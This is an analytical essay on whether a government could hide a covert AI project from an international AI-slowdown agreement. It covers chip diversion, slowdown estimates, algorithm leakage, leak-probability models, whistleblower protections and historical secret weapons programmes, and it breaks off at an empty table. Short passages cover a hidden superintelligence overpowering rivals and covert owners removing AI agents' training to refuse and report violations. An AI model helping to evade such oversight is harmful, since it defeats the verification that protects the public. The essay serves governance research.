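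The fullest version of this argument is in *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled Plan A that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A instead describes what the group recommends. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies publish all their AI research, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040.

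Neither government in the scenario trusts the other, so a supplement called "Covert AI Projects" considers what would happen if one of them hid chips before signing a deal. It expects that a deal would miss some chips, but argues that finding every one isn't necessary. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, summarises the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He says the two countries could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a government that had hidden the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

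To reach that conclusion, the paper estimates how much compute a government could divert and how slowly a project of that size would progress. It then has to allow for what the project could copy from others and the chance that somebody finds it.

### How much compute could disappear

A reader quoted the supplement's main estimate in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments were competent, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without the US getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. This is an 80 per cent interval, so there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. Under this wording, the US could still suspect a violation but would lack something close to a confident assessment.

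In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The upper figure matches ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute today.

The same reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100e, slightly more than Colossus 2. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, puts the median at roughly 0.5 per cent of world compute. The two figures agree if the world has 300 million H100e when the deal begins, which is possible if the deal begins in late 2029. The authors think a covert American project could probably divert a similar share, but they have studied that case less closely.

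AI chips have been diverted on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, although the smugglers had to evade export controls rather than a joint search by two governments.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, is less worried about smuggled chips. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. But a government may choose not to declare a data centre, and outside analysts have so far located far fewer than 99 per cent of AI chips.

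### From compute to speed

The second part of the argument is a rule for converting compute into speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems, would be six times slower with a tenth of the research compute. The 80 per cent interval is 3.5 to 8 times. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today.

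The scenario has a branch in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. About half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research, so the open projects have 200 times as much research compute. If each factor of ten slows progress six times, a ratio of R slows it by

6^(log₁₀ R)

where log₁₀ R is the number of factors of ten in R. For a ratio of 200 that number is 2.3, and the slowdown is about 60 times. Using 3.5 or 8 in place of 6 gives 18 or 120.

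| Hidden compute (H100e) | Open research compute is larger by | Slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500 times | 130 times | 29 to 270 |
| 500,000 | 200 times | 60 times | 18 to 120 |
| 1,500,000 | 67 times | 26 times | 10 to 44 |
| 2,800,000 | 36 times | 16 times | 7 to 25 |

Applying the rule beyond a single factor of ten is an assumption, and it could be wrong in either direction. A project might be too small to run some important experiments at all, which would make it even slower than the estimates in the table. Or researchers might learn most of what they need from small experiments, which would make the slowdown milder.

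In the scenario, the deal takes full effect about a year before racing companies would have built superintelligence. A hidden project that is 60 times slower and copies nothing would need 60 years to make that last year of progress. With the median 1.5 million H100e, it would need 26 years. It would finish in seven years, well before 2040, only near the corner of the table, with 2.8 million H100e and a mild slowdown.

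Under the same rule, size can matter more than time because the possible sizes of a project vary far more than the possible durations. This wider range can outweigh the smaller gain from each doubling of compute, which adds only about 70 per cent to a project's progress, whereas doubling the time it stays hidden doubles its progress. If the rule held over four factors of ten, which is a strong assumption, a project with 10,000 H100e would take a century to make as much progress as one with 1.5 million H100e makes in two years.

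Some independent work supports treating compute as the main constraint. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a theoretical model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The researchers checked one prediction against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of models. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, and the relationship was the same in both families.

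This is evidence about growth over time, so it doesn't confirm the sixfold figure, which compares a large project with a small one. If the model is right, though, it is bad news for a covert project that can't get new chips, because its compute would not grow.

### What a hidden project could copy

One reader of the scenario was baffled that the covert project took so long. The branch seemed to imply that the project would match the top human experts only in 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, although the deal had stopped everyone just a year short. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it.

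However, the project finishes much sooner than the simple rule implies. A slowdown of 60 times would put superintelligence in about 2090. The project instead takes 14 years to do one year's work, a slowdown of 14 times, which is below even the low end of the range. Much of the difference probably comes from research that the project copies, since Plan A requires companies to publish their training code and algorithms.

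*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much would leak under three possible policies.

| Policy | Who sees the research | Progress that covert projects could use |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone can read almost all training code and algorithms | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | Selected auditors and researchers work in isolation and pass on agreed safety information | 24% |
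| Algorithmic security | Auditors and researchers work in isolation and pass on almost nothing | 7% |

The author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and the other half from training compute. Under total transparency, two-thirds of the first half would leak. So would a tenth of the second half, through theft of *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Together these come to about 38 per cent. (The post labels the two-thirds as the share "defended", but the total only works if it is the share that leaks.)

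The AI Futures Project accepts this leakage because it thinks outside scrutiny makes AI development much safer. To limit the damage, it wants regulators to hold back new algorithms and let most progress come from building more data centres, since a covert project can download published algorithms but would still need its own data centres.

This would reduce what the project could copy but would not slow its own research. If open compute grew tenfold, the ratio in the scenario would rise from 200 to 2,000, but the hidden chips would work as fast as before. Tom Davidson, another researcher, also objects that the extra data centres would be "dry tinder", because if the deal collapsed, everyone could race much faster than they could have without it. The AI Futures Project is now interested in a version of the plan that would limit compute instead.

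A single breakthrough could change the calculation. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising approach to continual learning, which would let AI systems learn on the job from small amounts of data. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents argue until they agree on a ban, but the preliminary results are already public, and the authors call such a discovery "a huge gift" to any covert project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, points out that the scenario has no procedure for settling these disputes. A long dispute would give a covert team more time to work from the public results.

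It might help if regulators could steer companies towards algorithms that work well only at large scale, and the AI Futures Project lists this among its open research questions. A commenter on the scenario thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress already depends on scale. That seems to conflict with early findings, cited by Scher, that developers made most recent advances with very little compute. Both could be true, because a method discovered in small experiments may be useful mainly in large training runs.

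Stealing a finished model would help a covert project even more, since it could skip training and start from the frontier. In the scenario, governments quickly become confident that they can prevent such theft, and they resume AI development in January 2030. The authors say that the date is not essential, but that the plan depends to some extent on governments eventually agreeing whether theft is preventable. They also want better ways to limit what a project could gain from *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs.

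### Whether a hidden project needs to keep up

All of these comparisons measure the hidden project against the open ones. A commenter objected that 1.5 million H100e may be enough to build something dangerous, regardless of how much computing power everyone else has. The commenter estimated that this many chips could perform 1.5 million to 6 million petaFLOP (thousand trillion calculations) per second, while a human brain needs about one. The project might therefore run a brain-like AI at a hundred times human speed, and later train thousands of copies in different fields.

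The AI Futures Project replied that this consideration "goes the other way", because algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. It added that the 1.5 million figure doesn't account for detection. The reply is a good reason to expect the open projects to stay ahead, but it doesn't show that the hidden one would be harmless. The comparison with a brain is also weak evidence, since estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude and nobody knows how to write the program. A more practical comparison is with OpenAI, which ran its whole business and research programme in 2025 on not much more compute than the hidden project would have.

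Staying ahead helps the open projects only if they can defend against whatever the hidden one builds. They may be able to do so with far more compute and AI systems of nearly the same ability. But if the first superintelligence could quickly overpower everyone else, the hidden project's size would matter only because it determines when that happens.

The comparison also changes if the world stops frontier AI work, which the scenario calls Plan S. One author said that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have so many more, but might help more under Plan S. By 2040 the covert project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times better while everyone else made no progress. It might then be only a few years from fully automating AI research.

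The commenter who had proposed dismantling the chip industry was less worried. AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, so a covert project in a world without chip factories would soon run out of them. If the project progressed 60 times more slowly than the open projects, 500,000 H100e would achieve in five years about what the open projects achieve in a month, leaving aside anything it copied. A hidden superintelligence would also need robots and factories to gain military power, and in a world with few of either, rivals would probably notice it building them. The commenter argued that under Plan A, the robots and data centres would already exist, and a covert project could try to take some over.

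This reply depends on the project being unable to get new chips. It applies best to a project in a country that cannot make chips, and less well to one that starts with a hidden stockpile of spares.

Better chips and algorithms will eventually undermine the argument from size altogether. Scott Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no deal between distrustful governments can work. Even a very small hidden share of computing power would then be enough. He expects this to become a pressing problem within a few decades and considers it one reason a slowdown cannot last indefinitely.

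### How size and discovery work together

A slow project has to stay hidden for longer. At a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, the covert project in the scenario has about a 6 per cent chance of finishing before anyone finds it if it needs 14 years, and a 25 per cent chance if it needs seven. Adding chips would therefore speed up the work and shorten the time the project has to hide. The owner would have to weigh these benefits against the higher discovery rate that the extra buildings, power and staff would bring.

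Under an agreement, inspectors who miss a secret project in its first few years may still find it in time if they have already limited it to a small stock of chips. The AI Futures Project thinks it "very likely" that somebody would detect a project with the computing power of 500,000 H100 chips, though it is less sure of this than of the technology it expects by 2040.

Another objection, from a reader, was that a pause gives up the leaders' advantage, because everyone behind them, including any covert project, can use the time to catch up. The AI Futures Project replied that by 2040 governments in the scenario are very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to reliable lie detectors and auditing methods that protect privacy. Elsewhere in the same discussion, one of the authors put the chance of such lie detectors at only about two-thirds if AI development pauses at the level of top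 human experts, and said the plan doesn't particularly depend on them. Without them, governments would have to rely on the ordinary detection routes.

Hidden projects might not stay behind. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other countries to act, at around 20 per cent. Its author worries more that the deal will break down or seriously degrade, and a colleague estimates the chance of that at about 50 per cent in the first ten years. Twenty per cent is still high for a project that should be 60 times slower than its rivals, especially as the author thinks that neither government may attempt a large one. The author must therefore give considerable weight to the possibility that the central estimates are badly wrong.

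The AI Futures Project writes that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the scenario, and that they remain substantially uncertain. It thinks more research could improve the estimates considerably, and it would like to know whether governments or companies could do anything soon to make covert projects much less viable.

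## Would the people involved give it away?

Each extra year a covert project needs is another year in which any of its staff could talk. Some large organisations have kept secrets for decades, even though many people assume that a secret shared by thousands cannot last. Others of similar size have lost theirs within a few years.

### Large secrets, kept and lost

In 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of a civilian drug business. Two years earlier, the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning such weapons. Biopreparat grew to about 30,000 people at dozens of sites. Some sites did make vaccines and antibiotics, so many employees could do their jobs without learning what the whole organisation was for.

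Vladimir Pasechnik was the first insider to reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme to the West. He ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and no longer wanted to work on weapons. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a trip to Paris, and described a programme about ten times larger than Western governments had believed. American officials had suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the ban on biological weapons since 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Pasechnik's account made them confident of it. The British and American governments then pressed Soviet leaders in private, but it was 1992 before the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme.

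The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept two surveillance programmes secret for less time. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised it to monitor some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Nearly a dozen current and former officials had spoken to its reporters because they worried about the programme's legality and oversight. The second programme, PRISM, began collecting data from internet companies in 2007. Edward Snowden, a contractor who thought the public should know about the surveillance, exposed it in June 2013.

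The best-known counter-example is Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke German codes during the Second World War. It opened in August 1939 and had about 9,000 staff by early 1945. The British public did not learn of the staff's work until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret* and the government did not stop him. A few earlier accounts in Polish and French had attracted little notice.

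| Programme | People | Start | First major disclosure | What prompted it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | About 30,000 | 1974 | 1989, to British intelligence | A director defected | 15 years |
| NSA warrantless monitoring | Part of an agency of about 30,000 | 2001 | 2005, in the press | Officials doubted its legality | 4 years |
| PRISM | Part of the same agency | 2007 | 2013, in the press | A contractor objected to it | 6 years |
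| Bletchley Park | About 9,000 | 1939 | 1974, in a book | A retired officer wrote his memoirs | 35 years |

Bletchley Park is an imperfect example of thousands of people keeping a secret. John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded German messages to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union therefore knew about the project within about four years, though it had no reason to tell the public.

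Motives explain these cases better than the number of people involved does. Most people at Bletchley Park believed in the war effort, and the law required them to stay silent after the war. The NSA's internal critics believed the agency was breaking the law or betraying the public. The staff of a covert AI project might resemble either group, depending on whether they thought they were protecting their country or endangering everyone.

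### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a group of a given size could keep a secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. His model assumes that every member has the same small chance, p, of giving the secret away in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak exposes everything.

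Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sets out the derivation in steps. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If people act independently, all N members stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant discovery rate. The chance of exposure within t years is then

1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

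Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM, with 30,000 NSA employees and six years of secrecy, gives about 4.09 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, gives 4.20 in a million. The third case, misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory, involved about 500 people over six years and gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure to give the conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret.

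| People who know | Exposed within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Even chance of exposure after | Same, using the FBI figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 12% | 170 years | 3.2 years |
| 5,000 | 10% | 18% | 46% | 34 years | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 81% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 2 years | 8 months |

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but on the low estimate a group of 1,000 has a 96 per cent chance of keeping its secret for ten years. The conclusion depends partly on a strict standard that the chance of exposure must stay below 5 per cent. Even by that standard, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years in the model, or about 500 people for 25 years. A government that badly wanted a covert AI project might accept a much higher risk.

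The number of people in a real project changes over time, so Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, amended the formula to add up the risk from each moment. When the leak rate is small, the chance of exposure depends on the total number of person-years. A project that grew steadily from zero to 5,000 people over five years would accumulate 12,500 person-years and have about a 5 per cent chance of exposure, half that of a project with 5,000 people throughout. But people who leave a project still know about it, so the owner cannot undo the risk by laying them off.

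The formula also gives odd results for very large groups, because a yearly probability cannot exceed one. Grimes (2021) applied the same model week by week in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. For a supposed plot involving all 887,000 employees of 14 drug companies, the weekly version gives an even chance of exposure after 11 weeks, while the yearly version would give 37 weeks. For a project with a few thousand staff, the two versions give almost the same result.

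### Why the estimate of 4 in a million is unreliable

The main weakness of Grimes's estimate is that it rests on only three cases, all of which had come to light. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) points out that nobody can count successfully kept secrets, so nobody knows how typical the exposed ones are. If many others remain hidden, the true chance of a leak is lower than these cases suggest.

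The estimate could also be too low, because Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as keepers of the PRISM secret, although most of them probably knew nothing about it. If only 1,000 people had known, the same six years of secrecy would imply a leak rate 30 times higher, or about 123 in a million. Grimes acknowledges this and chose the large number deliberately, to get a lower limit for the leak rate. Even that limit is doubtful, because the same method gives lower rates for the whole staff of Biopreparat (about 1.6 in a million) and for Bletchley Park (2.2 in a million, ignoring Cairncross).

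The three scandals also have little in common, so an average over them would be a poor guide to a new case. Hagen notes that the Tuskegee researchers described their study openly in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense. Snowden, by contrast, had to plan carefully and take enormous personal risks.

Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. Each was an employee or contractor who found out about it. People who aren't on a covert AI project's staff might therefore expose it too, such as a researcher who wonders where a colleague has gone.

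The assumption that all members are alike may be the most misleading for a project that screens its staff. If 4,990 of a project's 5,000 employees would never talk, and each of the other ten has a 5 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak is 40 per cent a year. Nearly all of that risk would disappear if the owner screened out those ten people before hiring them. Adding another 1,000 employees who would never talk would not change the risk. Grimes accepts that p varies with how committed people are, but argues that even committed people make mistakes.

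Hagen's criticisms rule out using the model for precise predictions, but the model still shows how wide the uncertainty is. A project with 1,000 people has a 2 to 66 per cent chance of a leak within five years, depending on which scandal is used to estimate p. Ross adds that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit. How few people could build a frontier AI system therefore matters a great deal.

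### How many people a covert AI project needs

One starting point is the contributor lists for well-known AI models, which have 287 to 1,254 names. Baker and colleagues also counted the people developers called core contributors, and found 85 for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini. The definitions differ between companies, and the GPT-4 figure leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

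A covert project would also need support staff and officials to approve it. Adding a few hundred people for these roles gives a rough estimate of 500 to 2,000 who would know what the project was or could easily work it out. Thousands of builders and suppliers would know less. An electrician can wire a data centre without learning what its owner plans to train there, but could still tell an inspector that it exists.

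AI systems can now do some of the research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how far coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, speed up the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents, without human help, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for running finished models.

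In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. If each agent-workday replaced a full day of human work, a team that once needed 700 researchers could manage with about 170. The real reduction is probably much smaller, because more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still decided what to study and which results to pursue. Agents also cannot replace guards, electricians or the officials who sign the budget.

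A covert project would have to divert some of its hidden chips to run these agents, since it could hardly send its research questions to a commercial provider. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of computing a day, so this could be expensive. But a government more worried about leaks than cost may well choose to add a thousand chips rather than a hundred employees.

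A large cut in staff makes much difference to the chance of a leak only if people are fairly likely to talk. On Grimes's low estimate, reducing the number of people who know from 1,000 to 250 lowers the chance of a leak within five years from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. On the FBI figure, the same reduction lowers the chance from 66 per cent to 26 per cent.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects automation to make covert research harder to find, because AI researchers are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human ones. As a possible remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train their automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The owner of a covert project could remove this training or never add it, but somebody would have to do that work or order it, and that person could reveal the project.

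### How quickly AI companies leak

AI companies have had trouble keeping their unreleased work private. In November 2023, during the crisis over Sam Altman's brief dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had a project called Q*, which some staff thought could be a breakthrough. The following July, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on the same line of research under the name Strawberry. OpenAI released the first model from this work, o1-preview, in September 2024, about ten months after the first leak. Outsiders do not know exactly when the project began, so they cannot say how long it stayed secret before that leak.

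The Q* leak gave rivals reason for suspicion but very little information. For months, researchers outside OpenAI argued about what the name meant and whether the project was important. This fits Hagen's general point that a leak exposes a secret only if others believe and understand it. Rivals might learn no more from a single anonymous claim that a government has a hidden AI project than they did from the first reports about Q*.

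Leaked files can be more convincing than rumours. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public internet forum. Anyone who downloaded them could confirm that they were real. Meta had shared the weights widely, though, so this is weak evidence about how soon a closely guarded model would leak.

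Both companies operated in an open society where staff change jobs often, talk to friends at rival firms and know journalists. Neither could stop an employee from leaving the country. A military project would probably leak more slowly, though even the secret chip laboratory in Shenzhen eventually leaked.

### Paying and protecting people who talk

Governments could try to make leaks more likely. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported violations. Each receives 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects as a result. Scher proposes similar rewards for people who report covert AI projects, along with anonymity, protection from retaliation, and asylum for them and their families.

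The SEC funds its whistleblower rewards from penalties on the offending company, but a state caught breaking an AI agreement may never pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the rewards. Rewards may also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the claim by other means.

Potential whistleblowers also need a safe way to make contact. Encrypted messages offer little protection to an employee whose computer the state has hacked or whose desk is under a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that AI companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also show employees what the company had declared about their work and ask whether it was accurate. An employee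 who did not know about a covert project might still notice that the declaration left out half of a data centre.

These visits would work best against a company that was hiding forbidden work inside a known facility. In an open country, its employees could also go to the press or a lawyer. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But even there, inspectors could not count on a leak within the 90-day wait that Amodei proposed. If 1,000 people knew about a violation and were as likely to talk as the FBI case suggests, the chance that at least one of them would talk within 90 days is only about 5 per cent. Regular interviews could raise that chance considerably, because inspectors would not have to wait for somebody to come forward.

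In a closed state, the employees of an undeclared project would not be on the inspectors' list. The government would be unlikely to send them for an interview, and could watch their families, take their passports and give each team only the information it needs. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether rewards and protection could overcome a determined effort to keep employees quiet. A promise of asylum does little for someone who cannot reach a border. Pasechnik could defect partly because Biopreparat's civilian cover gave him a reason to travel to Paris.

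Inspectors could still look for people who should be on the list but aren't. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the staff a company puts forward with public records, such as research papers and social media. A covert project that recruited established researchers would have to explain why they had stopped publishing and attending conferences. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. A project could avoid such a gap in publications by recruiting unknown graduates and relying more on AI agents, but it would then have fewer people with experience of building a frontier system.

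## Would foreign intelligence services find it?

A foreign intelligence service doesn't have to wait for an insider to come forward, so it may know for years about a project the public has never heard of. The American wartime bomb project, two Iranian enrichment plants and a Syrian reactor give some idea of how long this can last.

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of building an atomic bomb in August 1942. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the project's personnel records to put the peak workforce at 125,310 in June 1944. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) gives nearly 129,000. Many more people worked on the project in total because turnover was high. At Hanford, where the project made plutonium, about a fifth of the construction workforce turned over each month. Wellerstein estimates that around half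 a million people, or one in every 250 Americans, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

Most Manhattan Project workers built or ran factories without knowing what the factories were for. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand staff at most. The project also hid its budget, disguised its sites and told very few members of Congress.

Small leaks were common. The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most were careless talk. In 1943, several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. One wartime press report even named a secret city and its director,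 Robert Oppenheimer, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. But few readers could have worked out what the project was, and it stayed secret from the public for three years, until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

The Soviet Union knew about the atomic bomb effort before the U.S. Army took it over. Britain decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, and within days an informant in the British civil service told Soviet intelligence, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. John Cairncross, who later spied at Bletchley Park, was then secretary to the official overseeing the research.

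The historian John Earl Haynes describes the next steps in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*. In late 1941 a physicist at Columbia University told a friend, a communist doctor, that American scientists were about to visit London to discuss an enormously powerful explosive. The doctor told Soviet intelligence officers in New York, who did not know what to make of it. Cairncross confirmed the visit. A few months later Moscow told the New York officers to make the bomb a leading priority.

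These reports did not immediately convince Soviet leaders. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the Allies were probably trying to lure the Soviet Union into costly and useless research, Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak*.

Getting inside the American project took longer. The Soviet civilian intelligence service, later called the KGB, had almost no success there until 1944. The FBI was watching many of the scientists, and the Army removed those it suspected. When the FBI saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting a Soviet officer, the Army drafted him and sent him to rural Canada. Soviet military intelligence did better, partly by luck. The US Army drafted George Koval, a Soviet agent, and assigned him to the project.

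In February 1944 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had already spied on the British programme, met a KGB courier in New York. He later moved to Los Alamos. In October Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist there, volunteered as a spy. Spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not American disinformation. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the bomb in August 1949.

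In 1944, the Manhattan Project's internal history wrongly concluded that American security officers had prevented any substantial loss of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. The owner of a covert AI project could make the same mistake, because a rival that has found the project may keep its discovery secret.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany, which learned almost nothing about the project. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) finds only scraps of intelligence. An informant in Switzerland told the physicist Werner Heisenberg about a new American heavy-water plant. By February 1945, German intelligence was asking an agent in the US where the Americans made heavy water, which some reactors need. But the agent was working for the FBI, and the huge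 reactors at Hanford didn't use heavy water.

The Americans had also deliberately misled Germany. In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, used captured German agents to tell Berlin that a few academics were working on atomic energy, and to name people who had nothing to do with the bomb. Groves thought Berlin would find a small effort easier to believe than none.

German scientists might still have noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, as Georgy Flyorov did in the Soviet Union. But the Germans were confident that they led the field and apparently saw little need to check. The size of the Manhattan Project therefore mattered less to whether a rival detected it than the rival's sources and curiosity. A covert AI project could likewise stay hidden from one government while another reads its reports.

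### Natanz

In 1985 Iran began a secret programme to enrich uranium, and in 2001 it started building a large plant near Natanz. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, if enriched further, be used in nuclear weapons.

The public learned of Natanz on 14 August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), described the site at a press conference in Washington. The US already knew about the site. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) cites a trade journal's report that satellite images and information about Iran's purchases had made American analysts increasingly suspicious from about late 2001. In mid-2002 the US gave the site's coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff checked them against commercial satellite images. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance,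 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) also dates an American briefing to nearly three months before the press conference.

The exiles themselves may have learned of the site from an intelligence service. Arms Control Wonk suggests that somebody leaked the American findings to them, while The Christian Science Monitor reports a widespread belief that Israel supplied the evidence. The exiles got an important detail wrong, describing Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December, a Washington research group correctly identified it as an enrichment plant.

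American officials were slow to correct the story because they did not want to reveal how they knew. One source may have been Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network that sold enrichment technology to Iran. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that American intelligence had recruited Tinner in the 1990s and left him in place to identify the network's customers.

Iran kept Natanz secret from the public for less than two years after construction began, and the United States became suspicious after about one. The enrichment programme stayed out of public view for 17 years, counting from 1985. Foreign governments had been telling the IAEA about possible undeclared nuclear work in Iran since the early 1990s, but the agency's inspectors could not check the suspected sites without Iran's permission.

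### Fordow

The discovery of Natanz made American agencies suspect that Iran would build another secret plant, so they looked for one. According to Fox News, satellite pictures of digging helped them find the site later known as Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran began construction there between 2002 and 2004 and resumed it in 2006, according to IAEA findings in Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

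Iran's secret enrichment plant was in tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base, and only the most senior officials of the country's atomic energy organisation knew about it, according to official American talking points published by the Institute for Science and International Security. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that American officials later said they had known about the site for several years but did not become highly confident that it was for enrichment until early 2009.

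Western governments waited to reveal Iran's secret nuclear site because they wanted a stronger case. Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* quotes a British official who compared the wait to "a stake-out of a building". American officials planned to reveal the site early in any talks with Iran, but Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. The US, Britain and France announced their own findings four days later, and inspectors visited the following month.

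Most news reports assumed that Iran had confessed because it knew the Americans had found the plant. Common Dreams (2009) disputed this, noting that American intelligence did not know why Iran had come forward.

The claim to have known about Fordow for several years also deserves some caution, because officials made it after the disclosure. In November 2007 American agencies had publicly judged that Iran probably stopped its covert enrichment work in 2003 and had not restarted it by mid-2007. They may have left their suspicions about Fordow out of the public version, or seen the tunnels without knowing what they were for.

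### Al Kibar

Syria started building a nuclear reactor with North Korean help in about 2001, at Al Kibar in its eastern desert. The builders enclosed the reactor in a plain, box-like building. American officials later said that in 2005 they had indications of a joint project in the area. They then found the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was for.

In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside the building that clearly showed a reactor. Its agents reportedly copied them from the computer of a Syrian nuclear official visiting Vienna. Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007, when the reactor was nearly ready to operate. The US publicly described the evidence in April 2008, and Israel did not officially admit to the attack until 2018.

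Syria therefore had about four years before American officials suspected a project in the area, and six before Israel and the US were convinced.

### Early suspicion and late certainty

The table sets out the four cases. Several of the dates are approximate, especially for the first indications.

| Project | Observer | Start | First indication | Confident assessment | Public exposure | Source that made the difference |
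|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
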